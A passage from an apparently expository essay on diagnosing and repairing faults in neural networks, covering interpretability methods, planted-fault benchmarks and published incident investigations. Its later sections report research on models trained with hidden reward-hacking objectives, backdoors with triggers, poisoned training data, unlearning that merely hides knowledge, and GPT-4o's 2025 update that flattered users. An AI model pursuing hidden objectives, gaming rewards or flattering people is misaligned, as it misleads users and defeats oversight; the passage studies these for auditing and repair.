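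Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the five examples Jonas and Kording present have no direct connection with brightness. Another method, which infers influence from the timing of activity, correctly detected that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

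Modules alone would therefore not solve the problem of diagnosis. They make repair easier for someone who knows where they are and what they do, but these experiments did not reveal either. An engineer also needs experiments that isolate a module's function. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor repeat a single operation while testing its transistors, or looking for parts that theory predicts, such as adders. They blame the methods and do not think a processor is impossible to understand.

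*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a result in a language model much like the Donkey Kong transistor. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, had to pick the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This seems to show that the 12 selected neurons contain knowledge about capitals.

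Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, and the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. So the neurons seem to provide a constant signal that the model needs to answer, and there is no sign that they hold information about Paris in particular. The comparison with random neurons could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

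### Features that depend on the starting point

Sparse autoencoders would help settle what a network represents if they always found the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of them on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the features' directions were within about 45 degrees of each other, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that write it back.

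By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features are easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its description scored 0.85 out of 1. The closest match in the other autoencoder was a feature for punctuation marks. An engineer who trained only the second autoencoder might never consider legal citations as a possible cause of a failure.

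Part of the disagreement comes from lack of data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. But the paper's proof of complete agreement assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. If two sets of features are equally good, more data will not rule either one out.

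Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report somewhat reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space each time, though their individual directions differed.

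This is like two people describing positions on a map with different axes, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west. Both can describe the same positions, and a repair that erases both axes gives the same result whichever pair the engineer uses. The choice matters when the repair erases only one axis. For a point 10 km to the north, erasing the "north" axis leaves nothing, while erasing the "north-east" axis leaves about 7 km to the north-west.

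Unstable features are also active on only about 0.18% of tokens, so their small average effect is less reassuring for rare failures.

### Bad features and bad descriptions

Even when everyone uses the same autoencoder, a low score for a feature's description has at least two possible causes. The feature may respond to a jumble of unrelated things, in which case the remedy is to retrain the autoencoder. Or the language model that wrote the description may have missed a real pattern, in which case the remedy is to rewrite the description. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people tell these cases apart. It shows them texts that activate a feature, along with descriptions by three language models and the descriptions' scores.

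Three experts each spent about two hours using it on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b. They labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the remaining features. In all three experts' results, most of the failures were attributed to the features rather than the descriptions.

Individual cases were harder. One expert rejected the description "missing" because few of the texts seemed to fit it, then noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". Both the feature and the description were fine. In another case, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The descriptions were accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary split only by comparing the two features.

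One of the researchers, helped by a language model, checked the labels by independently labelling 233 of the features. The three experts together scored 0.62 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of failure equal weight, compared with 0.36 for rules based only on the descriptions' scores. Those rules classified 58% of the jumbled features as well-explained.

But 0.62 overstates how well the experts did, because at least one of them had labelled each of the 233 features by hand. The labels that the classifier had extended to other features scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference labels were also largely one person's judgement. The tool seems good enough to find the most common kind of fault in a dictionary, but Kim and colleagues accept that it can't reliably identify exactly what is wrong with a particular feature.

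### Locating a fact and editing it

Two findings about a network can also seem to conflict because they answer different questions. ROME, an editing method from 2022, changed facts in the layers where experiments suggested that models store them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fact's location shows where to edit it.

The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, knew. To locate a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they added noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it could no longer produce the answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much this helped the model recover the answer. Finally, they tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing different layers.

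The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the measured location of each fact raised this only to 94.8%, partly because ROME worked almost perfectly in nearly every layer tested, which left little for location to explain. Other editing methods and other kinds of edit left more to explain, but location still accounted for at most another 3.2% of the variation.

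Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. If so, an engineer who changes a fact by editing one layer has not shown that the model stored the fact in that layer. The edit may be a good repair, but its success is weak evidence for the explanation that led the engineer to try it.

### When rival explanations recommend the same repair

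An engineer may not care which explanation is true if they all lead to the same repair. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling behaviour. They also mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. An engineer designing a bridge therefore doesn't have to choose between them.

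This reply is good when the explanations make the same predictions about everything the repair might affect, but it is less convincing when they have been compared only on familiar inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the translation model from assuming that doctors are men, and switches off the neuron that produces "el". This should remove "el" from translations of sentences about doctors, whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Testing the repair on every sentence in the training data would confirm this.

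But the two readings lead to different predictions for "The nurse lost his stethoscope". If the neuron responds to doctors, the repair will not affect this sentence. If it responds to men, the repair may make the model turn the male nurse into a woman, a new error that tests on familiar sentences would not have shown. A diagnosis should also predict side effects, so the two readings are not equivalent.

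Similar things happen in real models. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests. Researchers had identified it in chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with one version of a task can poorly explain what the model does on another version.

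Yavuz studied questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero could make a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This kind of copying worked in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of those, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could change the preference. The full groups of 12 also worked on rephrasings of the same question, but had much weaker effects on other questions.

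Researchers disagree about how often rival circuits differ in ways that matter. Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism, in which case the choice between them may be harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own rival circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.

An engineer can often find out without deciding which explanation is true, by testing an input for which the explanations predict different effects of the repair, such as the sentence about a male nurse for the translation neuron. Such a test can take little effort. Yavuz needed only activations from other questions to expose the constant signal. This supports only the milder form of the fourth premise, that separating rival explanations takes more work than people usually do. Thinking of the right rival explanation is harder, because an engineer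 who has never considered that the neuron might respond to men has no reason to test a sentence about a male nurse.

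## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

A repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Hase and colleagues, for example, found that edits to many different layers could change the same fact. With a natural fault, there is no known cause to check an explanation against. Experimenters who plant a fault know which weights they changed and how, so they can check whether an investigator looked in the right place and whether a repair reversed the fault or only covered it up. They also know how well the network worked before the fault, and so how much a repair could achieve.

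Software engineers have long used this method. In mutation testing, they put small faults into a program and count how many the tests catch.

### How Bench the Weights works

In November 2026, Faro and colleagues published the most thorough experiment of this kind on neural networks. They had an AI agent plant two or three faults in each of 42 public, trained networks. Seventeen of the networks process language, 13 classify images, and the rest do other jobs such as recognising speech or estimating depth. The networks have between 1 million and 230 million weights, with a median of 23 million, and the faults change at most 3% of the weights.

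The faults delete nothing. They move weights, reorder them or flip their signs, so the network still contains everything needed to restore it. The agent had to rework each set of faults until it passed three tests:

- The faults are hard to spot. The changed weights look like normal trained weights, and the damage shows only when the network runs.
- Shortcuts don't work. Deleting the damaged part, averaging it with its neighbours or refitting a layer to sample data recovers less than half of the lost performance. Undoing one fault and leaving the others recovers less than 20%.
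- An exact repair exists. The agent has to write one that uses only the tools and budget a solver would have and that restores about 100% of the original performance.

The agent tried 71 networks and produced 50 problems that passed. Faro and colleagues then dropped eight because simple tricks could solve them.

A second AI agent, the solver, receives the damaged network and its score. It also receives the original network's score, but the instructions attribute this to "another network with the same architecture" and do not mention any damage. The solver has 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, each of which runs the network on a batch of examples. It can write code to analyse the weights and may edit up to 3% of them, but it may not compute gradients or do any training. A separate program then tests the edited network on examples the solver has never seen, and calculates

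recovery = (repaired − modified) / (original − modified),

where each term is a score. If a classifier's accuracy was 71% originally, 12% with the faults and 49% after the repair, the recovery is (49 − 12)/(71 − 12), or 63%. A problem counts as solved at 75% or more.

The formula compares the functions that the networks compute rather than their weights, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in one layer and also swapping the next layer's weights for those neurons does not change the function. Many of the planted faults make only half of such a swap.

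### Two faults in a digit classifier

A small classifier of handwritten digits shows how the faults make each other harder to diagnose. Its first layer has 16 units, each of which responds to a pattern of strokes, and its second layer combines their outputs into a score for each of the ten digits. Without faults, it classifies 98% of 600 test digits correctly.

One fault mirrors six of the units, so that each responds to its pattern flipped left to right. The other makes the second layer read those six outputs in the wrong positions, with unit 5 in the position meant for unit 7, and so on. This is what the second layer receives in unit 7's position:

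| State of the network | Pattern that arrives in unit 7's position |
|---|---|
| Original | Unit 7's pattern |
| Both faults | Unit 5's pattern, mirrored |
| Only the mirroring undone | Unit 5's pattern |
| Only the order undone | Unit 7's pattern, mirrored |
| Both undone | Unit 7's pattern |

Each of the six positions gets the wrong pattern until both faults are gone. By itself, mirroring six units reduces accuracy to 68%, and mixing up the order reduces it to 63%. A solver that undoes only one of the faults recovers almost nothing.

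Looking at the weights doesn't help much, because each layer looks normal and only the match between them is wrong. A mirrored stroke detector still looks like a stroke detector, and the second layer contains the same numbers as before in a different order.

Trial and error can't work either, because the solver has only 50 forward passes. Six units can be chosen from 16 in 8,008 ways and ordered in 720 ways, which gives about 5.8 million combinations. Refitting the second layer on 50 labelled digits recovers only about a third of the loss. That layer combines the units' outputs using 16 × 10 = 160 weights, so 50 examples are probably too few to set them well, and six of its inputs would still be mirrored.

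A solver can make progress by running the network and recording which digits activate each unit. The second layer's weights show which digits each position should favour. Any mismatch between the two is a specific clue about what is wrong, which the solver could not get from the overall score.

### What the agents repaired

Faro and colleagues tested 19 AI models twice on each of 42 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average and solved 30 or 31 problems, depending on the run. GPT-6.2 Sol came second, recovering 49% and solving about a third of the problems. The other 17 models recovered between 4% and 38%. No model released before September solved more than one problem, so this ability is only a few months old.

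Most attempts either restored a network almost completely or hardly helped. Averaging each model's two attempts at a problem gives 798 results, of which 78 reached at least 95% recovery and only 34 fell between 60% and 95%. One would expect this pattern if the faults protect each other as intended.

GPT-6.2 Astra alone solved 13 of the problems, and at least one other model solved another 18. No model solved the remaining 11. Those also have exact repairs within the solver's budget, but the agent that wrote the repairs had also planted the faults. It had instructions to work as if it knew nothing about them, which is hard to do. So the 11 problems may be too hard for current models, or 25 minutes may be too short for anyone who doesn't know the answer.

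The scores measure repair, so they are only indirect evidence of diagnosis. A high score is still fairly good evidence that the agent found the faults, because the second acceptance test rules out the usual ways of raising the score without finding them. A low score is weaker evidence that diagnosis failed, because an agent could correctly explain one of two faults and still recover nothing.

### Finding the right place and giving up on it

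To measure diagnosis more directly, Faro and colleagues counted a fault as found if the solver edited one of the damaged groups of weights, or named a damaged layer and the right kind of fault. Thirteen of the 19 models met this standard in at least two thirds of their attempts, but only one of the thirteen, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved more than about a third.

Locating faults proved easier than repairing them partly because this measure of locating is lenient. When solvers named a specific layer, a random choice among layers of the same kind would have been right about half the time, because the faults often affect many layers. Picking three such layers at random would give an 88% chance of including a damaged one (1 − 0.5³). Models beat chance by 4 to 26 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a damaged layer as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did and solved almost nothing.

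Solvers most often failed by editing a damaged group of weights and then undoing the edit. Of the edits they undid, 85% had not raised the score. A solver that keeps only edits that raise the score will undo the first half of a correct repair, because the score hardly moves until the second half is in place. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of their edits that did not raise the score, while most other models kept a quarter to a third.

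In one text classifier with two faults, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found and corrected the first fault, but the score did not change. Fable undid its correction. Astra kept its own for a reason that did not depend on the score, which was that the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and it went on to solve the problem.

Stronger solvers also tended to use better tests, such as running the network on the same examples before and after an edit. Suppose accuracy is about 50%, and an edit corrects 25 answers out of 1,024 but spoils 5, a gain of about 2 points. If the solver used a fresh batch for each measurement, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.2 points, so the gain would be indistinguishable from noise. On the same batch, only the 30 changed answers matter, and a split of 25 to 5 is very unlikely to be luck.

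Bad output is usually caused by damage in an earlier layer, so the common diagnosis that the output layer needed refitting was right at most 11% of the time. Even GPT-6.2 Astra once spent 19 minutes on a layer that only looked broken before it found the damaged one.

More time helped a great deal. Faro and colleagues gave three models different time limits on nine of the problems:

| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours | Median forward passes in 2 hours |
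|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% | 93 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% | 303 |

The two-hour runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes instead of 50. In the 25-minute runs, none of the three models typically used all 50, so time was the constraint. In the two-hour runs they typically used more than 50, so some of the improvement may depend on the higher limit. Either way, much of the difficulty in these problems came from the amount of work needed to find the faults, not from anything that made them impossible to find.

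### Do successful edits come from understanding?

Takehi and colleagues introduced the name "weight-space programming" for editing a network's weights directly, without a training algorithm, in a blog post on 2 November 2026. They reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify the game a small network had been trained to play, write game-playing networks from scratch, and repair a control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station* (2026) gives the control network's size as 171,664 weights, so the repair changed about 6,000.

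In their most striking result, GPT-6 Astra edited 131,072 weights (0.016%) of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit probably removed something, such as a tendency to get stuck in a loop, that had kept the model from using what it already knew, since so small a change is unlikely to have taught it mathematics. Nobody had planted this weakness, so the result is especially relevant to natural faults, but there is also no known cause to check the explanation against.

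*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested such abilities more systematically, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Unlike recovery, its score penalizes side effects. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement, but lowers the network's performance by 10% on a test of its other abilities, scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Large edits and heavy use of computing power lead to smaller deductions.

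GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on reading small networks, at 0.93, and scored 0.86 on writing networks from scratch. Repair was harder, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 0.57 on the nine repair tasks it attempted and Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 0.40 on all 13. When the network to be repaired was a language model, no agent came close to a fix fitted with gradients. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating count as zero until a person reviews them. Marasini and colleagues also did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which was by far the best at repair in Bench the Weights.

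One set of tasks tested whether models could tell if a network could be repaired at all. The network might have a skill that is blocked, which a small edit might release, or it might never have learned the skill. An engineer has to judge which is true before choosing between editing the network and training it further. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse.

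Two critics have questioned whether weight-space programming involves much understanding. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no way to run the classifiers. One had learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the dataset's standard order, classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude found this division in the weights and named the dataset.

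Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped those four together, so it had picked up real information from the network. But it gave the wrong class names because it relied on the standard order. Output 2, for instance, is normally "bird" but now stood for "airplane". When Ahmed scrambled the weights so thoroughly that the network did no better than chance, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals.

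These tests give good reason to distrust what a model says about a network it has only read. They cast less doubt on the results on repair, because Ahmed tested one model, mostly once per condition, and did not test editing. The solvers in Bench the Weights could also run the network and find out when they were wrong.

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, makes a different objection, which is that formulas can do much of the work. One of Yao's formulas adjusts a layer so that its output gets closer to a desired output. For a single weight, it is

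change = Σ(shortfall × input) / (Σ input² + λ),

where λ is a number that keeps the edit small. Suppose the weight is 2, the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the outputs should be 3, 6 and 9. The current outputs are 2, 4 and 6, which fall short by 1, 2 and 3. With λ = 0, the change is (1 + 4 + 9)/(1 + 4 + 9) = 1, and the weight becomes 3. Nothing in this calculation requires knowing why the weight was wrong.

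On a set of editing tasks in the OpenWSP benchmark, Yao's formulas scored 81 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 76. On WeightBench's tasks about models stuck in loops, the formulas scored 0.37 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.28. So a successful edit on these tasks does not show that whoever made it understood the fault.

But the formula needs the desired outputs, and nobody knows those for a layer in the middle of a broken network. Faro and colleagues also chose their faults so that refitting a layer would recover less than half of the loss. Yao accepts that language models remain useful for planning, and found that they did much better with the formulas. Kimi K3.1 averaged 10 points on 15 tasks when it wrote its own editing programs, 30 with standard mathematical tools and 66 with Yao's. Some of the trouble agents have with repairs seems to be in the numerical work rather than in deciding what to repair.

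*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that AI editors taught weaker models new tasks about as well as ordinary training did, partly because the editors already knew something about the tasks. When the editors had to rely on the 16 examples alone, only the strongest one stayed close to ordinary training. The edits worked across different wordings of a task only if the editors had been told to expect those wordings.

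Diagnosing a fault matters to an engineer mainly because it helps predict what an edit will do. Someone who finds that six units are mirrored knows which weights to change and can expect the change to help with every digit. If they instead find an edit by searching for a higher score, they know only that it worked on the examples they tried. In Bench the Weights, the models Qwen4 Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached 75% recovery on the examples they could see but almost never kept it on the hidden ones.

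### Behaviours trained into language models

Researchers can also plant a fault by training a language model to behave in an unwanted way, then asking investigators who don't know about the behaviour to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. For instance, if its training indicated that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong.

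Four teams investigated, and three discovered the hidden objective. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke behavior that would reveal the objective, so their success is not evidence that examining the network's internals would have been enough.

The experimenters in such a game know what they trained the model to do, but not which weights produce the behaviour, so they can grade investigators on naming the behaviour but not on locating it. Faro and colleagues point out that the same is true of AuditBench (2026), which turned the game into a benchmark for AI investigators. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on another automated benchmark,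 agents with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, did better than agents without them.

Single neurons can help as well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron before and after extra training, in models with several kinds of planted fault. Some models had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. Others had learned to misbehave broadly from training on narrow examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentioned that trait. In each case the comparison led the researchers to neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they built auditing methods that could find the behaviour from the weights.

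The extra training mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so an auditor may still be able to use descriptions of the neurons written before that training.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seem to have hidden the knowledge, through something resembling a backdoor, rather than removed it. The models do badly on questions about it, so someone who looked only at their test scores would conclude that the knowledge was gone and would not expect it to come back.

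OpenAI researchers compared two versions of a model in a similar way, using features from sparse autoencoders. Because testing every feature would have been impractical, they selected those whose activations differed most between the two models, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether it caused the unwanted behaviour. They warn that the features that differ most may not cause the behaviour, so the selection can miss the ones that do. The method also requires two closely related models.

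Faults planted in training data allow a similar test. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a poisoned dataset and a clean one, both made up of another model's answers. Training on such answers can pass on an unwanted trait even after someone removes every answer that obviously shows it. Their method identified the planted trait without using any prior information about what it was.

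Removing a planted behaviour is often harder than detecting it. Anthropic had earlier used a set of questions to find a direction in a model's activations that could reveal when a backdoor was active. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing activations along a direction built from the same questions, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a real user would not know the trigger. No single push removed the backdoor from a whole family of models without breaking them, and multiple-choice tests could miss the damage to the models' written answers.

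### From planted faults to natural ones

Bench the Weights shows that an AI agent can diagnose and repair a network with many millions of weights, often within 25 minutes. This is strong evidence against the view that such networks are impossible to diagnose. The lessons about method should also apply to natural faults. An engineer who suspects several faults shouldn't discard a well-supported correction just because the score hasn't changed, and should compare versions of a network on the same examples.

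But the solvers had the original network's score, which an engineer usually lacks. A solver that has brought a classifier to 49% accuracy can infer from a similar network's 71% that something is still wrong. Without that figure, it couldn't rule out that 49% is the best the network can do. The poor results on WeightBench's impossible tasks suggest that current agents would struggle to tell a remaining fault from the network's limit.

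An exact repair also existed for every problem, because the faults only rearranged what the network had learned. Many natural faults have no such repair. The network that did badly on names from one ethnic group had probably seen too few of them, and rearranging its weights would not supply the missing examples. The network that learned to detect an artefact in heart recordings may never have learned to recognise a heart attack. Even after a perfect diagnosis, fixing such a fault would take new data and more training rather than a small edit.

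The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, is also more than 100 times the size of the largest network in Bench the Weights, which has 230 million. Faro and colleagues have not tested whether the same methods work at that scale, and WeightBench's weak results on language models are a reason for caution.

Experiments with hidden behaviours use larger models, but they also give investigators an artificial advantage. Training a model on one narrow subject often shifts its activations even on the first few words of unrelated text, and comparing these activations with the original model's can reveal the subject. A fault that arises during long and varied training may leave no such trace, and there may be no earlier version of the model without the fault to compare against.

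In other ways the planted faults are harder than natural ones. Faro and colleagues rejected any fault that was easy to spot or that a simple trick could fix, so a filter multiplied by 20, like the one in *Mixed Signals*, would probably have failed their first test. They also made sure that correcting only one fault would bring almost no reward. Natural faults don't have to be so well hidden or so closely linked, so agents' success rates on them could be higher or lower than those in *Bench the Weights*.

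The faults also come from one family, and the AI agents that designed them may have preferred some kinds over others. An agent can plant only the kinds of fault it thinks of, while natural faults can be of any kind. Nobody knows in advance how many natural faults there are, so an engineer may find one cause of a failure, see the score improve and stop, without learning that others remain.

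## Investigations of real failures

Investigators of a real failure have no planted fault to check an explanation against, so they have to test the explanation by its predictions. If a recent change to the software caused the failure, undoing the change should end it. If bad training data caused it, a search should find data of a particular kind. Several AI companies have published accounts of such investigations since 2025. The cases differ in where the fault lay, how long it took to find and how much remains unexplained.

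### Faults in the code that runs a model

A company that offers a language model to the public runs it on serving software, which splits the model across chips, processes many users' requests together and takes shortcuts to save time. A bug in this software can make the model's answers worse even though its weights are fine. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such bugs silent errors because the software keeps running and reports no problem. They collected 90 of these errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs, and studied the 70 that developers had resolved.

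The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was lower accuracy on standard tests. That reveals very little about the cause, because the causes were spread almost evenly over the software:

| Where the cause lay | Share |
|---|---|
| The serving program's own logic | 30.6% |
| The definition or settings of the model | 25.5% |
| Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic | 24.5% |
| Rounding, with no logical mistake anywhere | 19.4% |

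An engineer who always guessed the most common cause would be wrong more than two thirds of the time.

One of these bugs affected Gemma 3, in which some layers use only a window of recent text while others can use all of it. vLLM applied the window to every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, dropped by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. In one answer, the model correctly calculated that some sandwiches cost $15, the chips $3 and the cookies $2, but then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15. Someone who saw only this answer would probably blame the model's arithmetic.

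In over 60% of cases, developers switched settings on and off or built a minimal example that still failed. In about half, they compared the program with one they trusted. They also inspected activations and searched old versions of the code for the one that introduced the fault. Binary search can find it among 1,000 versions in at most ten tests, but only if an earlier version worked and the failure appears every time.

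Gu and colleagues automated the comparison with a trusted program. Their system, Ekka, gives the same prompt to the serving program and to a reference program, and uses AI agents to work out which components correspond. It then looks for the place where the activations begin to differ. Rounding causes harmless differences everywhere, so Ekka also runs the reference at high precision and calculates, for each component,

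error ratio = (serving program's distance from the high-precision result) / (reference's distance from the high-precision result).

The ratio is the serving program's distance from the high-precision result divided by the reference's distance, which comes from rounding. If the reference is 0.020 away and the serving program is 0.021 away, the ratio is 1.05, and rounding can explain the serving program's error. If the serving program is 0.5 away, the ratio is 25. In sound components the ratio stayed below about 1.4 in 99% of cases, while in faulty ones it ranged from 3 to more than 1,000. A faulty component also passes bad input to the components after it, so Ekka picks the earliest component from which the ratio stays high.

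In tests on 17 real bugs, Ekka's list of three suspected components included the faulty one in 80% of single attempts, and in 88% of cases when it had five attempts. Two general-purpose coding agents did considerably worse. A diagnosis with Ekka cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, and the developers confirmed all four, though one of these bugs is also among the 17.

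These are good results on bugs that are fairly easy to reproduce. Of the 70 resolved bugs, 36 were in the parts of the software that Ekka examines, and only 12 of those went into the test because the others needed special hardware, very large models or unusual conditions. Ekka also identifies only the faulty component, so a developer still has to find the faulty line and work out what else a fix would change. It requires a repeatable failure and a correct reference program, so Gu and colleagues don't recommend it for faults that depend on the timing of requests, for example.

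### Three bugs at the same time

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three bugs that overlapped:

| Bug | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 2 September |
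| A compiler bug | 25–26 August | Sometimes lost the most probable next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests at first. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with such a routine change. A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

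The company's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Errors are also hard to detect when only a small share of requests is misrouted. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server. Even if all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by less than one percentage point, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points.

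The compiler bug shows how a correct diagnosis can lead to a new failure. Before choosing the next token, the program has to find the most probable candidates, and it used a shortcut that was meant to make mistakes only about improbable tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced this to operations that ran at different levels of precision and so gave different results for which token was the most probable. They fixed that fault and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the shortcut, which could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

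The engineers had explained the old problem correctly but did not foresee what else their repair would affect. With the newly exposed bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The outcome also depended on which operations ran before or after and on whether debugging tools were on. Eventually the engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on the company's specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

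The engineers suspected that the compiler bug had also affected Sonnet 4, but they never managed to reproduce it there. They rolled back the change for that model as a precaution.

A similar episode followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes one cause as a new instruction to use at most 25 words between actions. It was added to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but broader ablations during the investigation showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic reverted the change four days after shipping it. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the code changes behind the episode. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found another of the bugs, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

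### An update with several suspects

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage their anger. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The repair was quick because it did not depend on a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

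Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 4 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 2.5 points after any one change and by 1 point after any two, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by half a point. Testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

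The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the effect of combining the changes. It could have trained versions of the model that each left out one change, then measured how much each version flattered. Without that comparison, the thumbs ratings might have caused nearly all of the effect or very little of it. OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory makes flattery worse in general.

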